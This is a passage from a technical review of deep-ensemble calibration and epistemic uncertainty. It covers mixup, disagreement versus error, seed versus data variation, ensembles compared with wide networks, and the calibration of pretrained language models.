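Ensembling also worsened calibration in one test on corrupted images, where deep ensembles were known for performing well. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with mixup on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with added noise. The single networks had an average ECE of 6.6%, while the ensemble had an ECE of 15.1%, although its accuracy was five points higher. Scaling the ensemble's averaged predictions with a single temperature reduced its ECE to 1.7%. In the benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, the single networks were overconfident on corrupted images, so the lower confidence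 produced by ensembling helped.

A related test compared CIFAR-10 images with pictures of unfamiliar objects. The gap between the median entropies of the two groups was 0.34 for single networks, 0.36 for the ensemble and 0.52 for the scaled ensemble. Averaging alone therefore barely widened the gap. The larger gap after scaling doesn't necessarily mean better separation, because changing the temperature changes the entropy scale and can widen the gap without reducing the overlap between the two groups.

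Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, found the same problem with larger networks and full training sets. They used a 28-layer Wide ResNet and three kinds of ensemble: separate runs, Monte Carlo dropout, and BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, adding mixup made every kind of ensemble more accurate but worse calibrated. On ImageNet, it raised BatchEnsemble's ECE only slightly, from 2.0% to 2.1%.

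Wen and colleagues attribute the problem to soft labels. Most images in these datasets clearly belong to one class, but mixup trains the network to give that class less than full probability. That can help a single overconfident network, but an ensemble already lowers its confidence where its members disagree, so mixup lowers it a second time. Label smoothing, which also softens the labels, raised the ensembles' ECE on CIFAR-10, particularly when it took at least 20% of the probability away from the true class.

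AugMix, which distorts training images but leaves their labels alone, did not have this effect. Wen and colleagues combined it with ordinary mixup, and also with a version that applied mixup only to classes on which the network was currently overconfident, updating the list of classes after every pass through the training data. The table gives ECE for BatchEnsemble.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
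|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 1.0% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| AugMix and mixup | 1.7% | 2.8% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| AugMix, with mixup for overconfident classes | 0.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 4.4% |

Mixup hurt on clean CIFAR-100 images but helped on corrupted ones, where the ensemble would have been overconfident without it. The selective version of Mixup did best in every column.

These experiments show that an ensemble's calibration depends on the balance between its members' confidence and their disagreement, which have separate causes. Softening the labels can change the members' confidence without giving them any information about alternative solutions. This also changes the share of overconfidence that disagreement accounts for, and that share is meaningless once the members are underconfident.

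### Adjusting the disagreement itself

One temperature cannot correct an ensemble, or a single network, that is underconfident on ordinary inputs and overconfident on unusual ones. Rahaman and Thiery found this kind of pattern in ensembles trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They measured how far each test image lay from the nearest training image, using features that another network had learned without labels. The ensembles' entropy rose with distance, but too slowly, so accuracy fell faster than confidence. Temperature scaling each member did not remove the trend.

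*JUCAL* (2026) adds a second adjustable number that acts on the disagreement. Let $f_m(x)$ be the logits of network $m$ and $\bar f(x)$ the average of all the networks' logits. The adjusted prediction is

$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\bar f(x) + c_2\,\bigl(f_m(x) - \bar f(x)\bigr)}{c_1}\right)$$

$c_1$ is an ordinary temperature, and $c_2$ scales each network's distance from the average. Setting both to 1 gives a plain deep ensemble, and setting $c_2 = 0$ removes the disagreement. Without further training, the method tries a grid of values and keeps the pair with the lowest NLL on held-out data.

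Suppose two networks in a two-class task both give one image a logit of 2, but give a second image logits of 1 and 3. A plain ensemble assigns the images probabilities of 0.88 and 0.84, so it hardly distinguishes them. Setting $c_2 = 3$ changes the second image's logits to −1 and 5, which lowers its probability to 0.63, while the first image's probability stays at 0.88.

On text classification tasks, *JUCAL* reports NLL up to 15% lower and sets of likely labels up to 20% smaller than other calibration methods achieved. In some cases, an ensemble of five networks with both adjustments beat temperature-scaled ensembles of up to 50. These are best cases from a preliminary version of the work, and NLL again reflects both calibration and informativeness.

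Still, this is some of the better evidence that disagreement matters for uncertainty on individual inputs. If the networks disagreed at random, changing the weight given to their disagreement would not help predict which answers were wrong. But the method would be unnecessary if different seeds already produced the right amount of disagreement. *JUCAL* points out that batch size, weight decay, learning rate and dropout all affect how much an ensemble's members differ, and that people usually choose these settings for other reasons.

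The amount of disagreement therefore depends partly on the training recipe. Fitting $c_2$ on a held-out set can correct it for similar inputs, but applying the fitted value to unfamiliar inputs is extrapolation, as it is with a fitted temperature.

### When disagreement equals error

The effect of logit scale drops out if we ignore the probabilities and count only predicted labels. Treat each network as certain of its answer, so that it gives class A a probability of either 1 or 0. Its confidence is 1, and its deviation is simply its error rate. For an input on which a share $q$ of the networks choose A, twice the variance is $2q(1-q)$, which is the chance that two networks picked at random give different answers. The formula becomes

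$$D(\text{vote shares}) = \text{average error} - \text{average disagreement}$$

The same subtraction works with more than two classes if we define the deviation as the mean of $\sum_k p_k^2$ minus the probability given to the true class. With two classes, this equals Rahaman and Thiery's definition.

If the vote shares are calibrated, so that inputs on which 70% of networks predict "cat" are cats 70% of the time, the deviation is zero and disagreement equals error. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that disagreement and error were nearly equal in practice. This was surprising because measuring disagreement requires no labels. Jiang and colleagues also showed that the equality follows if the vote shares are calibrated class by class.

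Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the calibration this argument assumes is as hard to check as the error itself. Checking calibration requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. We therefore can't use the equality to establish a network's accuracy on new data unless we have some other reason to think the vote shares are calibrated there.

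The objection applies to using disagreement to estimate error. But we can study what explains overconfidence on labelled test sets, which is where the equality between disagreement and error was observed. Where the equality holds, the runs disagree by just the amount needed for their fully confident votes to combine into calibrated probabilities.

Jordan trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 4, 16 or 64 passes through the data, 60,000 times for each duration, and also tested 60,000 untrained networks. The fully trained networks averaged 94.4% accuracy, and the best and worst were 1.4 percentage points apart. But when he ranked them on one half of the test set, the top quarter were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, so the luckiest seeds had hardly produced better networks.

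The networks' errors on different images were close to independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would be expected to classify both correctly, and 21.83% did.

Suppose a share $\varepsilon_i$ of networks misclassify image $i$ out of $n$ images. If errors on different images are independent, the variance of the test error across runs is $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. In a two-class task, this equals the disagreement divided by $2n$, or the error divided by $2n$ if disagreement equals error. With an error of 5% on 10,000 images, the standard deviation should then be 0.16 percentage points.

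Jordan tested this prediction on 511 two-class tasks, made by splitting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way. The formula explained 99.6% of the variation between tasks. This indirectly but strongly supports the claim that disagreement and error are nearly equal on CIFAR-10.

It also helps explain why an ensemble that averages its networks' full probabilities can be underconfident. If the spread of the networks' votes alone already gives about the right amount of uncertainty, averaging the probabilities adds any uncertainty in the individual networks' predictions and makes the total too high.

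The equality is much less exact elsewhere. Figures from the experiments by Summers and Dinneen and by D'Amour and colleagues allow the comparison.

| Networks | Test images | Average error | Disagreement | Error minus disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 14 layers | CIFAR-10 | about 10% | 10.7% | about −1 point |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 24.1% | 16.0% | 8.1 points |
| ResNet-50 | ObjectNet | 74.1% | 50.9% | 23.2 points |
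| BiT, fine-tuned | ImageNet | 13.8% | 6.4% | 7.4 points |
| BiT, fine-tuned | ObjectNet | 48.0% | 25.3% | 22.7 points |

Disagreement between the ResNet-50 networks accounted for about two thirds of their error on both ImageNet and ObjectNet. But the error was three times as high on ObjectNet, so the part that disagreement didn't account for was also three times as high. An ensemble that reported its vote shares as probabilities would therefore be much more overconfident on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, even though its members disagreed far more often there.

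For BiT, disagreement accounted for only about half of the error. All the BiT runs started from the same pretrained network, which probably made their mistakes more alike. These shares are calculated as if every network were certain of its answer, so they would be different for the networks' actual probabilities.

Jordan found another sign that dataset shift changes how runs relate to each other. Among 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, he estimated that the standard deviation of true accuracy between runs was only 0.034 points on ordinary photographs, but 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Under shift, some runs really are better than others, and their errors on different images are no longer close to independent, for reasons he did not identify.

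### Random seeds and different data

Each of these experiments trained all its networks on the same examples. A different sample of training data would also have led to different functions, and a deep ensemble doesn't include that uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) compared the size of this uncertainty with the effect of the seed.

They used the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by reweighting the existing data. Each reweighted dataset gave every training example a random positive weight. For most tasks, they trained ten networks with different seeds on each of ten reweighted datasets. For ImageNet, they trained four on each of four. They then used the entropy-based measure to split the total disagreement between predictions into two parts. The seed part is the disagreement among networks trained on the same reweighted dataset. The data part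 is the disagreement that remains between datasets after averaging over seeds.

| Task | Data part relative to seed part | Deep ensemble's conflict relative to seed part |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Skin lesions, small network on pretrained features | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| News topics, fine-tuned TinyBERT | 0.42 | 0.88 |

The seed mattered more than the data in every task. An ordinary deep ensemble, trained on the original data, recovered most of the part due to the seed and ranked the inputs in nearly the same order. By these figures, it captured roughly 55% to 80% of the total.

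The part due to data may be even smaller than it appears. Averaging over four seeds does not remove all the seed noise, which probably explains some of the conflict between the ImageNet datasets. These results also fit with Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who found that bagging did not improve their ensembles.

Logistic regression with overlapping classes is the opposite case, because all of the disagreement comes from the data and none from the seed. Jain and Bates illustrate their method with such a model, and the bootstrap's predictions closely resembled samples from the Bayesian posterior.

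They prove that the bootstrap estimate approaches the Bayesian one as the data grow, but only for models that contain the true function and have a single best setting of the weights. Neural networks violate the second condition and may violate the first. The theorem therefore applies only to models in which the seed doesn't matter, which excludes the networks in the experiments, where it matters most. It is reasonable to read the measurements as showing that a deep ensemble's disagreement is the larger part of a network's epistemic uncertainty, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

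Jain and Bates suggest that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than additional data would. A larger ensemble averages out variation from the random seed, but neither the seed part nor the data part of the uncertainty includes mistakes that every network shares. Both parts would be close to zero on the images in which Shah and colleagues mismatched digits and vehicles, because reweighting the training images would not change which digit was paired with which vehicle.

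## Ensembles against larger single networks, from 2022

The experiments so far mostly compared an ensemble with one of its own members. That favours the ensemble, because five networks have five times as many weights as one, and the same computing power could train a single larger network. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found no evidence that disagreement between solutions gives an ensemble anything that a larger network lacks.

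### Two parts of an ensemble's uncertainty

Abe and colleagues measure the uncertainty of a prediction as $U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$. This is 0 when one class has all the probability and 0.5 when two classes share it equally. For an ensemble with average prediction $\bar p$, it splits exactly into two parts:

$$U(\bar p) = \sum_k \text{Var}_m\left(p_{m,k}\right) \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U(p_m)$$

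The first part is disagreement, which is the variance of each class's probability across the members, summed over the classes. The second is the average uncertainty of the individual members.

Suppose two networks give an image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 of being a cat rather than a dog. Their own uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The variance between their predictions is 0.04 for each class, so disagreement adds 0.08, for a total of 0.42. If both networks had given 0.7, the total would still be 0.42, but all of it would come from their own uncertainties.

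An ensemble's uncertainty includes disagreement among its members, which a single network lacks. If that disagreement is why ensembles handle shifted images better, it should be higher on shifted images than on familiar ones with the same average member uncertainty.

### Disagreement at equal member uncertainty

Abe and colleagues formed ensembles of five networks from ten designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They tested them on three kinds of shifted images:

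- **Repeated collections:** CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 contain new photographs, gathered by the same procedure as the originals. Networks still do worse on them.
- **A different source:** CINIC-10 has the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but its photographs come from ImageNet.
- **Synthetic corruption:** these are the original test images with added noise, fog and similar damage.

Disagreement was higher on shifted images overall, as earlier studies had found. But among images where the members' average uncertainty was the same, disagreement was nearly the same on familiar and shifted data. The difference was about 1% for Wide ResNets on CINIC-10 and for AlexNets (an early design) on ImageNetV2. In most other cases it was a few percent or not statistically significant. Some exceptions occurred under synthetic corruption, such as one DenseNet on very noisy images, but they followed no pattern across networks.

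An invented example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose disagreement is 0.02 on easy images and 0.10 on hard ones, whichever test set they come from. If 80% of the familiar images are easy, their average disagreement is 0.036. If only 40% of the shifted images are easy, their average is 0.068. The average nearly doubles because the shifted set has more hard images, and a single network's predictions can also be uncertain on them.

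Arithmetic may explain part of the similarity. With two classes, total uncertainty can't exceed 0.5, so if members' average uncertainty is 0.4, their disagreement can add at most 0.1. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) points out that some levels of disagreement are also impossible when members are nearly certain. For example, if five members are certain and choose between two classes, their disagreement is 0 when they all agree and at least 0.32 when they don't. These limits don't make the similarity inevitable, though. Confident members could still have disagreed more often on shifted images, but for the most part they didn't.

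A more serious problem is that dataset shift also affects member uncertainty. Each network may become less sure of an unfamiliar image, so comparing images at equal member uncertainty removes some of the effect of unfamiliarity. Abe and colleagues contrast their ensembles with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that they fitted to 25 points on a line. Its uncertainty was much higher away from those points, even at the same noise level. But the Gaussian process separates noise from ignorance by construction, while a classifier's probabilities mix them, so the two are not quite comparable.

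Abe and colleagues conclude that an ensemble's members are not true samples from a Bayesian posterior and that people should be careful about treating disagreement among members as epistemic uncertainty. Both conclusions seem right. But the test does not relate disagreement to errors, so it does not show that disagreement is useless. Members can disagree more on one image than on another with the same member uncertainty, and *JUCAL*'s results suggest that such differences help predict which answers are wrong.

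### One wide network in place of four

Abe and colleagues then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with a single network of the same depth but much wider layers. They matched the two on performance rather than number of weights. Both had 94.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10.1, the ensemble had 86.1% and the wide network 86.3%. Their Brier scores were also nearly equal.

Abe and colleagues also found that the ensemble and the wide network tended to improve on the same images. For each image, they calculated how much each model improved on the Brier score of one ResNet-18. The correlation between these gains was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Since averaging improves a member's expected Brier score by exactly the amount of disagreement between members, Abe and colleagues interpret disagreement as an estimate of how much a larger network would gain.

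Some of that correlation is automatic, because both gains are differences from the same ResNet-18's score. Even three unrelated sets of scores with equal variance would give a correlation of 0.5. However, Abe and colleagues repeated the comparison with pairs of ensembles and pairs of single networks, which are a suitable control because they share this artifact, and found no statistically significant difference from the original results.

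Finally, they tested robustness. Earlier work had found that a network's accuracy on familiar images largely predicts its accuracy on shifted ones, so a plot of one against the other for many networks is close to a line. A method is "effectively robust" if it does better on shifted images than this line predicts. Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks from a pool of 137 for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. The ensembles followed the same trend as the single networks for accuracy, NLL and Brier score. Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles that mixed designs did too.

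The evidence is weaker for calibration. A network's expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar images barely predicted its ECE on shifted ones, so there was no trend to compare the ensembles against. On CIFAR-10.1, the ensembles had some advantage in ECE. Abe and colleagues relied mainly on a squared version of calibration error, on which ensembles had no advantage. But on ImageNet, the trend for that measure explained only about 11% of the variation between models, so the trend is a poor baseline.

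### Whether a substitute rules out multiplicity

Even if a larger network can replace an ensemble in every respect, the small network's overconfidence may still be due in part to the solutions it left out. In the earlier example where 80% of the networks chose class A with a confidence of 0.95, averaging gave the correct probability of 0.77. Each network was overconfident because its answer depended on the seed and its confidence didn't reflect that. A larger network might give 0.77 on its own because its answer depends less on the seed, in which case enlarging the network would fix the same problem as averaging.

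If this were true, we would expect the larger network to improve most on the images where the ensemble did, and it did. The ensemble's expected gain is the disagreement between small networks. But hard images could also explain the match. They leave the most room for improvement, and small networks tend to disagree on them, so a wide network could improve there for reasons unrelated to the seed.

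The 2022 results are therefore evidence against the idea that good uncertainty estimates require several solutions at prediction time. They don't explain why a single small network is overconfident. To explain that, we would need to know why a larger network behaves like an average of smaller ones.

### When an infinite ensemble equals one wide model

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied this with random-features models, in which training adjusts only the last layer. Unlike the single model that Clarté and colleagues analyzed, each ensemble member here draws its own random features, so members differ. The task is to predict a number. The main theorem rests on these assumptions:

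- Each member has more features than there are training examples and fits the examples exactly.
- Training has no penalty on large weights, and it returns the exact fit with the smallest last-layer weights.
- Extreme feature values are rare, and no feature duplicates the others so closely that an exact fit becomes impossible.

Most earlier work also assumed that the features behave like Gaussian variables. The features of real networks don't, so Dern and colleagues drop this assumption.

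As a single model gets wider, chance differences in its features average out, and its prediction approaches a fixed function of the data. A narrower model predicts the same function plus an error that depends on its random features. According to the theorem, these errors average to zero, so an infinite ensemble of narrow models gives the same prediction as one infinitely wide model at every input.

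A small example suggests that the equality is only approximate for very narrow models. Suppose there is one training example with target 1, and each random feature is equally likely to be one of two kinds. The first kind equals 1 at the training input and −2 at a new input, and the second equals 2 and 1. An infinitely wide model predicts 0 at the new input. A model with two features predicts −2 if both are of the first kind, 0.5 if both are of the second, and 0 if it has one of each. An infinite ensemble of two-feature models therefore predicts −0.375. With 200 features per model, the difference from 0 shrinks to about 0.002, so the theorem is still a good approximation for wide models.

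Experiments by Dern and colleagues are consistent with this. They used housing data to compare ensembles with single models that had the same total number of features or weights, and found nearly identical test errors, both for random-features models and for ensembles of small fully trained networks. They also proved that the gap between the infinite ensemble and the wide model grows at most in proportion to the penalty on the weights, so a small penalty makes little difference.

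If the ensemble's average matches the wide model, disagreement among members measures how far a member's prediction would typically move if that member became much wider. This agrees with what Abe and colleagues saw on individual images. Whether disagreement also measures uncertainty depends on the features. With Gaussian features, it is proportional to the variance of a Gaussian process, which gives it a Bayesian meaning. With ReLU features, disagreement and the Gaussian process variance differed considerably from one input to another.

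*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* gives another reason to doubt that the size of the disagreement measures uncertainty. Where the data leave a prediction open, disagreement depends on how widely the starting weights vary, which is a setting of the training procedure. In the model with two weights, the prediction at (1, −1) always equals the starting difference between the weights, so doubling the spread of the starting weights quadruples the variance between runs on the same data. Disagreement at that point correctly shows that the data don't settle the answer, but its size is arbitrary.

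The theory applies only partly to classifiers, because an ensemble of classifiers averages probabilities rather than logits. If two members give logits of 0 and 4, the average logit is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but the average of their probabilities is 0.74. A wide network that reproduced the average logit would be more confident than the ensemble. *Ensembling over Classifiers* (2022) shows more generally that averaging probabilities can change a classifier's systematic error, while averaging them after a suitable transformation reduces only the variation due to chance. So even if the theorem held for the logits of deep networks, a wide network would not necessarily match the ensemble's lower confidence.

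### Averaging inside a network

Kirsch (2025) proposes in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that large networks average internally. He starts with explicit averaging. If someone trains 24 networks and splits them into two groups of 12, each group's average is close to the average over all possible runs, so the two averages nearly agree. The total disagreement among the 24 networks is the disagreement between the groups plus the disagreement within them. Most of it is within the groups, so comparing the two averages misses it.

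Kirsch confirmed this with 24 Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, which he divided into groups. As he made the groups larger, the disagreement between them on images of house numbers, which the networks had not been trained on, shrank towards zero. This disagreement also became slightly less reliable for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

He hypothesizes that a wide network resembles one of these groups. Each layer sums the outputs of many units, which could cancel out chance differences between them, as averaging networks does. Two wide networks would then agree even if each contained parts that disagree. To look for this pattern, he trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST digits, and others with hidden layers up to 128 times wider. The detection score measures how well conflict separates digits from clothing pictures, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

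| Width | Accuracy on digits | Conflict, digits | Conflict, set with ambiguous digits | Conflict, clothing | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 98.0% | 0.040 | 0.183 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| 4× | 98.6% | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| 32× | 98.7% | 0.011 | 0.084 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| 128× | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

Conflict fell by three quarters on digits and by about half on clothing, while accuracy hardly changed. If a network 128 times as wide were like an average of 128 independent networks, conflict would have fallen to roughly a hundredth of its original level. It levelled off far above that, so any internal averaging must be over strongly correlated parts. The detection score rose slightly in this task despite the lower conflict. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath had earlier found the same drop in conflict, but with detection getting much worse for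 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

Kirsch then tried to recover the hidden disagreement by searching one of the wide MNIST networks for ten subsets of weights that each classified the training digits well but overlapped as little as possible. These ten sub-networks had an average conflict of 0.086 on clothing pictures, compared with 0.114 for ten separately trained networks of the same width. A single trained network can therefore contain several functions that disagree. This is weak evidence that the full network works by averaging them, because he was looking for differences and might have found them in any large network. When he used overall uncertainty to detect clothing, the sub-networks also did slightly worse than the intact network. He acknowledges that the experiments don't prove the mechanism.

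If Kirsch is right, agreement between large networks is a poor sign that the data determine the answer. Internal averaging might also make a network's probabilities more moderate, and he suggests that this could be why larger networks often look better calibrated. Guo and colleagues found the opposite trend in 2017, with wider networks being more overconfident. Growth in the logits could outweigh any internal averaging, so the hypothesis alone gives no firm prediction about calibration.

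### Ensembles of larger or longer-trained members

If networks become more alike as they grow, the members of an ensemble of large networks disagree less, so combining them does less to correct their confidence. The workshop paper *On the reversed bias-variance tradeoff in deep ensembles* (Kobayashi, von Oswald and Grewe, 2021) reported a result consistent with this. Enlarging the members well beyond the size needed to fit the training data worsened the ensembles' test loss, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs. Longer training had a similar effect, which suggests that ensembles can benefit from stopping training early.

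The two-class formula for averaging offers a possible explanation, since it implies that calibration suffers if the variance between members shrinks faster than their overconfidence. Longer training also inflates the logits, which makes each member more overconfident. Kobayashi and colleagues' finding is therefore compatible with multiplicity being one source of overconfidence, but it shows that an ensemble may not correct overconfidence from other sources.

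The best settings for a single network may not be the best for an ensemble. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out that people usually tune weight decay and early stopping on one network, then train every member with the same settings. The paper studies tuning them for the ensemble as a whole.

### Forcing members to disagree

Could one restore the missing disagreement by training for it? Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tried four ways of doing so in 574 ensembles of three or four networks. One of them trains all the members together on the loss

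$$\ell(\bar p, y) + (\gamma + 1)\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ell(p_m, y) - \ell(\bar p, y)\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy. The bracket is the amount by which the members' average loss exceeds the ensemble's loss, and it grows with disagreement. At $\gamma = 0$ the formula reduces to the members' average loss, as in ordinary training. A negative $\gamma$ makes disagreement cheaper, while a positive one penalizes it.

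The effect depended on network size. The small networks were LeNet and an eight-layer ResNet, and the large ones included an 18-layer ResNet and a Wide ResNet.

| Training | Ensembles of small networks | Ensembles of large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages disagreement | Better in 73% of cases | Worse in 61%, no significant change in 29% |
| Discourages disagreement | Worse in 56% | Similar or better in 74% |

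On ImageNet, strong encouragement lowered an ensemble's accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%. NLL, the Brier score and ECE followed similar trends to accuracy.

Abe and colleagues attribute this to large networks being right and confident about most images. If four networks each give the correct class a probability of 0.99, making one of them disagree can only make the ensemble worse. Lowering that network's probability to 0.6, for example, reduces the ensemble's from 0.99 to 0.89. Training that encourages disagreement can't limit it to images the ensemble will get wrong, because there is no way to identify them in advance. An ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the test images on which this training created the most disagreement. If the explanation is right, the harm should also be smaller when members are less confident, and it was smaller for networks trained with label smoothing.

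They also built more than a thousand ensembles from networks of different designs, which provide variety without a penalty. Among ensembles whose members performed equally well, those with mixed designs did slightly better. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which hardly disagreed. This seems to conflict with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that larger members made the ensemble's loss worse. The results may differ because the stronger networks in the 2023 study often had better designs as well as more weights.

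These experiments are evidence against the idea that more disagreement is always better, but not against multiplicity as a cause of overconfidence. The penalties create disagreement on labelled training images, where the data already determine the answer. If neglecting other solutions causes overconfidence, it should do so on inputs where the data don't determine the answer, which is why DivDis applies its penalty to unlabelled images from the new setting. The amount of training data may matter for the same reason. *Something for (almost) nothing* (2023) reports that its method produced more diverse ensembles than usual on small and medium-sized training sets, and that these ensembles were better calibrated, sometimes by a wide margin.

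### Agreement without knowledge

Work from 2025 and 2026 has found more cases where ensemble members barely disagree. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied networks that make predictions about linked items, such as sensors on a road network. Separately trained networks gave very similar predictions, even on shifted inputs where their errors grew. Averaging their predictions improved NLL by less than 3% on those inputs. On traffic data, a Gaussian process with much higher epistemic uncertainty had a better NLL. The extra uncertainty was therefore useful, but comparing training runs had not revealed it.

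Pretraining causes a similar problem. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to stay in one low-loss region and differ too little for averaging to help much. This fits D'Amour and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned BiT networks disagreed less with one another than ResNets trained from scratch did.

However, disagreement doesn't always shrink quickly as models grow. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), a tenfold increase in parameters reduced it by only about 17% to 37%, and ensembles became more competitive with larger single models as scale increased.

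## Language models, 2022 to 2026

A language model is also a classifier, because it takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining fits these probabilities to a huge body of text by minimizing the cross-entropy loss. Developers rarely pay to pretrain a large model twice, so almost everyone who uses one relies on a single solution. If ignoring the other solutions were enough to cause overconfidence, these models should be badly overconfident.

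### Calibration after one pretraining run

In early tests, large language models estimated their uncertainty well. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, where the answer is a single token. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) found the same for the base model, which had only been pretrained.

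Later measurements on ordinary text are consistent with this. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, by Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, reports the expected calibration error (ECE) of next-token predictions on web pages collected in August 2026. The ECE was between 0.4% and 1.6% for ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and between 0.6% and 1.3% for 13 Qwen base models with up to 72 billion. By comparison, the 110-layer ResNet that Guo and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 16.5%.

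Longer answers are harder to assess, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 0.7. They ran more than 650 such tests on trivia and mathematics, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were nearly all well calibrated, including models with under a billion parameters. The more accurate models were no better calibrated than the less accurate ones.

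Fifty answers sampled from one language model all come from the same weights, so they are not an ensemble of separately trained models. Suppose the model from one pretraining run assigns the answer "Paris" a probability of 0.7, and the model from another run would have assigned it 0.3. Drawing a thousand answers from the first model only estimates its 0.7 more precisely, while averaging the two models' probabilities would give 0.5. Repeated sampling measures the spread of answers within one solution and leaves out any variation across the solutions that other runs would have found.

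### Why pretraining might produce calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues explain calibration in terms of the loss. If a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on 60% of them, lowering its confidence to 60% on the whole group would reduce its average loss from 0.696 to 0.673, counting each answer only as right or wrong. They prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment that depends only on its confidence in its top answer can lower its test loss.

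They then assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This is plausible, and they cite a proof of a weaker claim.

The theorem concerns loss on new text, whereas training lowers the loss on training text. In pretraining the two losses are nearly equal, because the data seldom repeat. An image network trains on the same photographs hundreds of times, which lets its logits keep growing. A language model trains mostly on passages it has not seen and keeps making mistakes on them. Excess confidence therefore raises its loss immediately, which makes confidence less likely to outgrow accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues tested finished models and did not vary how often the data repeated, so this part of the explanation still needs a direct test.

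The researchers did test another prediction. To adjust its confidence in an answer, a model must be able to predict, before writing the first word, how its own answers will be distributed. The researchers trained small add-ons to predict this distribution for Qwen models on school mathematics problems, and the models whose distributions were easier to predict were better calibrated. Writing out the reasoning first should make calibration worse, since the model cannot predict what answer the reasoning will lead to. Base models did become miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned first, but they became underconfident. The most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, even when the answers were far from unanimous.

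The training loss is a reason to expect a single run to produce a model that is calibrated on text like its training data. This reasoning does not depend on the other solutions that training could have found.

### What an ensemble of language models can reveal

A calibrated model can still be ignorant, like the classifier that gives both classes 0.5 whatever the input. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore measure ignorance by loss. Part of the loss is irreducible, because the next token would be uncertain even to a perfect model. For a calibrated model, the remaining, reducible loss equals the information in the context that the model fails to use. To find out how much of it a comparison of runs can reveal, they split it in two:

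$$\underbrace{\bar L - E}_{\text{reducible}} \;=\; \underbrace{\bar L - L_{\text{ens}}}_{\text{visible}} \;+\; \underbrace{L_{\text{ens}} - E}_{\text{invisible}}$$

Here $\bar L$ is the average loss of the separate runs, $L_{\text{ens}}$ is the loss of their combined prediction, and $E$ is the irreducible loss. The visible part, called the spread, is the loss that combining the runs removes. The invisible part includes every error the runs share, such as errors from their limited size.

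They combine runs by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling the result to add up to 1. Suppose only two words are possible, and two runs give the first word probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The ordinary average is 0.70 and this geometric average is 0.75. The loss of the geometric average is 0.11 lower than the runs' average loss, whichever word comes next. This gap, the geometric spread, depends only on how much the runs disagree, so one can calculate it without knowing the right answer. With a small number of runs $S$, they multiply the spread by $S/(S-1)$ to estimate its value over all possible runs.

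Training many large models was not feasible, so the study mostly used public models that already existed in several versions. It had 6 to 10 seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes, and three seeds per size of DataDecide and Delphi, two other public families. It also used small character-level models trained for the study. Comparisons above 10 billion parameters relied on related releases, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, which differ in more than the seed. The table gives the smallest and largest models in three of the seed families. Loss and spread are in natural-logarithm units per byte of text.

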